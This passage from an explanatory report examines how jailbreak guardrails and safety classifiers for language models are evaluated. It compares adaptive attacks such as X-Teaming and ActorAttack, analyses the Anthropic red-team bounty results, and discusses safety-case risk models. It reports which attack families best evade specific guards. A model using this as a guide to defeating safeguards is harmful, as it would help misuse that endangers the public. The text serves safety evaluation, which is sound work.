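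Adapting does not always make an attack strong. With GuardReasoner checking prompts, TAP succeeded only 3% of the time and LLM-Fuzzer 1%. X-Teaming did far better, but using several turns may matter as much as adapting.

A defence that does well on fixed attacks can still fail badly against an attacker who adapts to it. According to Fomin's summary of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

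### Attackers use whatever works best

An average detection rate over attack families applies to an attacker who picks a family at random. In the jailbreak test by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected 84.4% of the harmful prompts overall. It detected between 89% and 97% in eight of the nine technique groups, but only 11.6% in the ninth. An attacker who knew this would use the ninth group, if the protected model could understand such prompts.

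Ranking by the worst group would also change the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected only 75.8% overall, but it detected 44.4% in its worst group, a higher rate than any of the other 18 systems had in theirs. Grok 4.1 Fast and Lakera Guard were within the margin of error of that rate. Even these three systems missed more than half the prompts in their worst group, and they wrongly flagged many harmless prompts written in the same way.

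The next table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the experiments by Wang, Ji and colleagues. The GuardReasoner and WildGuard results are for the versions that check prompts.

| Guardrail | Average of nine attacks | Most successful attack | Second most successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 91% | 49% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 92% | 14.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 96% | 15.0% |
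| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 64% | 36% |

GuardReasoner has the best average, but it gives no protection against an attacker who uses X-Teaming, the most successful attack in every row. Gradient Cuff has the best worst case, though 64% is still far from safe. It also blocked 8.3% of ordinary instructions, more than any other guardrail in the study. If an operator could stop X-Teaming another way, the last column would matter more and GuardReasoner would be the better choice.

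The worst family's rate depends on which families the tester included, and adding another can only raise it or leave it unchanged. It also tends to be too high when the tester tries few prompts from each family. Suppose nine attack families each have a true success rate of 5% and the tester tries 100 prompts from each. The highest of the nine measured rates will typically be about 8%, just by chance. The tester can reduce this bias by testing the worst family again with new prompts. Reporting the worst rate beside the average, with the number of prompts behind each, lets readers judge both.

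### Trying again

Most tests count one attempt per attack, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05% or lower.

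The number of attempts an operator allows therefore matters as much as the error rate. If a bank accepts 4% of fakes and locks an account after three failures, a fraudster has about an 11.5% chance of getting into each account. Without the lock, the fraudster could keep trying and would eventually get in.

It is also a strong assumption that repeated attempts succeed independently of each other. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on an unprotected model, it mostly succeeded on the same requests each time. Consider two systems that both give harmful answers to 1% of attempts. In the first, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. In the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker will have answers to about 63% of the requests from the first system and 1% from the second. A test that tries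 each request once cannot tell the two systems apart. Testers would have to repeat the attempts and report how the share of requests answered grows with the number of attempts.

### When a weakness becomes known

The asserted priors in a joint cost are also fixed, but traffic changes. If somebody publishes a method that works, more people will try it, and people using weaker methods will switch to it.

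In the worked example, the guarded model answered 71 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a million prompts. Suppose attackers learn that ActorAttack works 16.2% of the time and all switch to it. The system then gives 162 harmful answers. If there are also ten times as many attackers, it gives 1,620, almost 23 times the original number. For the guardrail that blocks 1% of benign requests, the joint cost rises from 0.042 to about 0.20, even though the guardrail and the model haven't changed.

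The joint cost also leaves out how quickly the operator notices and repairs the weakness.

### Paying people to break the system

Developers can test against adaptive attackers more directly by hiring people to try to defeat the system, a practice called red-teaming. Two papers from Anthropic describe unusually large red-team exercises in which participants attacked the language model and its classifiers together.

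In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. They reason that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon, so one successful answer matters less than a method that works repeatedly.

The researchers invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They described the system's architecture to participants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the system to answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

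A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a version of the tested model without safety training. An answer passed if it scored at least half their average score. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and their own estimates.

None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five. The most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

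Sharma and colleagues used that participant's record to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a long project. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, an attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four, so an attacker's chances would depend heavily on which steps the project needed.

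The exercise also uncovered problems that a fixed set of prompts would probably have missed. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. Many of the best-scoring reports had exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers, and their answers were less useful than the scores suggested.

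The system that produced these results also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for any public service. A different version, covering chemical weapons, added only 0.38% to the refusal rate, but the paper reports only automated tests of it. It blocked 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The paper's two headline results, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and few extra refusals, therefore describe different systems.

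The researchers also replayed a sample of the red team's prompts against improved classifiers, which covered the original subjects and refused about 1.74% of traffic. Fewer attacks succeeded than before, but this was a test on fixed attacks because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody had written the prompts to target the improved system.

### Later red-team results

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on four systems with low refusal rates. They used eight questions and the same half-detail standard, and defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight.

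| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions, and their makers reported that finding one took 27 hours on average. This design had survived the first exercise with a very high refusal rate, but it had universal jailbreaks when tuned for ordinary use. One attack on the single-exchange classifier also got answers to all eight questions, after 100 hours of work.

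Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two newest systems. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and much effort. Whether a bounty programme finds an attack therefore depends on who takes part, how long they try and what they stand to gain.

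The vulnerability counts are also very small. If the production system had been as weak as the oldest design, red-teamers sending 198,000 queries would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer designs gives stronger evidence that they are better. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate.

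Even that comparison is imperfect, because queries in different exercises may not be equivalent. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000 while cutting rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The systems also protected different versions of Claude.

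### The attacker's time and the developer's

A developer cannot tell from a rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries whether a system is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example is about a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

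The red team in this plan measures the effort needed to get harmful requests answered. Each member tries a representative set of these requests. For each member, the developer plots the number answered against the time spent, instead of reporting a single success rate.

Banning accounts also slows attackers down, but banning red-teamers would interrupt the test. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and this determines how long the penalty is.

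The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

risk = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year to cause the harm, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are prepared to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower the risk by making the same progress take longer. If a novice makes *Q* requests per unit of time, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

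*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a novice needs eight weeks with an unguarded assistant to have a 10% chance of success, and safeguards raise that to twenty weeks. If 30 out of 100 such people would persist for eight weeks but only four would persist for twenty, the safeguards may prevent most of the harm even if an attacker can eventually beat them. A test that records only success or failure cannot show this.

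Clymer and colleagues used the same approach to simulate a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears after release and makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice using the jailbreak still needs time to finish the project. A developer that kept a promise to repair the system or restrict access within one month would act in time. Developers therefore have to continue red-teaming after release, and the plan includes searching the internet and black markets for jailbreaks that other people have found.

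The simulation behind the three-month margin assumes that a released jailbreak does not change how often anyone attempts the harm. This is doubtful, since the paper itself warns that people may find and share jailbreaks. Risk in the formula is proportional to *a*, so doubling the attempts would double the risk, and risk would reach the limit sooner. A cautious developer could assume more attempts from the start.

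Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts must estimate how many people would try and how long they would persist, which is no easier than estimating how often people send jailbreaks. The argument also works best for harms that take weeks and many requests. If an attacker needs only a few answers and a few days, a month is too slow, and the paper does not resolve that case.

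### What fixed tests are still good for

Defenders of fixed held-out sets can reply that red-teaming is a poor way to compare systems. The ASVspoof organisers scored every entrant on the same recordings, and another team could repeat the test. A red team learns as it goes, its members differ in skill, and its rewards vary between exercises. Giving each of the 33 systems in BELLS-O as many red-teaming hours as Anthropic's production system received would also take more than 57,000 hours in total.

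This is a good reason to keep fixed tests, especially for choosing between designs and for measuring how much a detector's performance drops on an attack family missing from its training data. But it doesn't justify treating the results as estimates of security. Two laboratories can measure the same 2% attack success rate on the same prompts, and that figure can still be a wrong estimate of how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

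A bad result on a fixed test is more informative than a good one. An attacker can always use the attacks in the test, so if one family of attacks succeeds half the time, a well-informed attacker can expect to do at least that well against the same model and guardrail. A low success rate doesn't limit how well an attacker can do, because they may find a better attack. Fomin therefore treats tests on left-out datasets and tests with adaptive attackers as complementary checks before release.

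Researchers can make adaptive testing more repeatable by automating the attacker and fixing the number of attempts. Everyone then runs the same procedure, although the prompts differ from system to system. But the result applies only to that attacker. The guard model that stopped nearly all the attacks from Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search did much worse against an attacker that rewrote its prompts with a language model.

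Developers can also turn a red team's work into a fixed test. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used to train a classifier. This let them compare many designs quickly without paying for a new red-teaming exercise each time. The attacks are realistic, but the red-teamers had aimed them at earlier systems.

Such a collection also becomes less useful as developers use it to make decisions. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that minimised attack success on the same exchanges they used to report the result. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the effect there was probably small. But a developer who makes many such choices on one collection will gradually fit the system to it, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead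 to overfitting.
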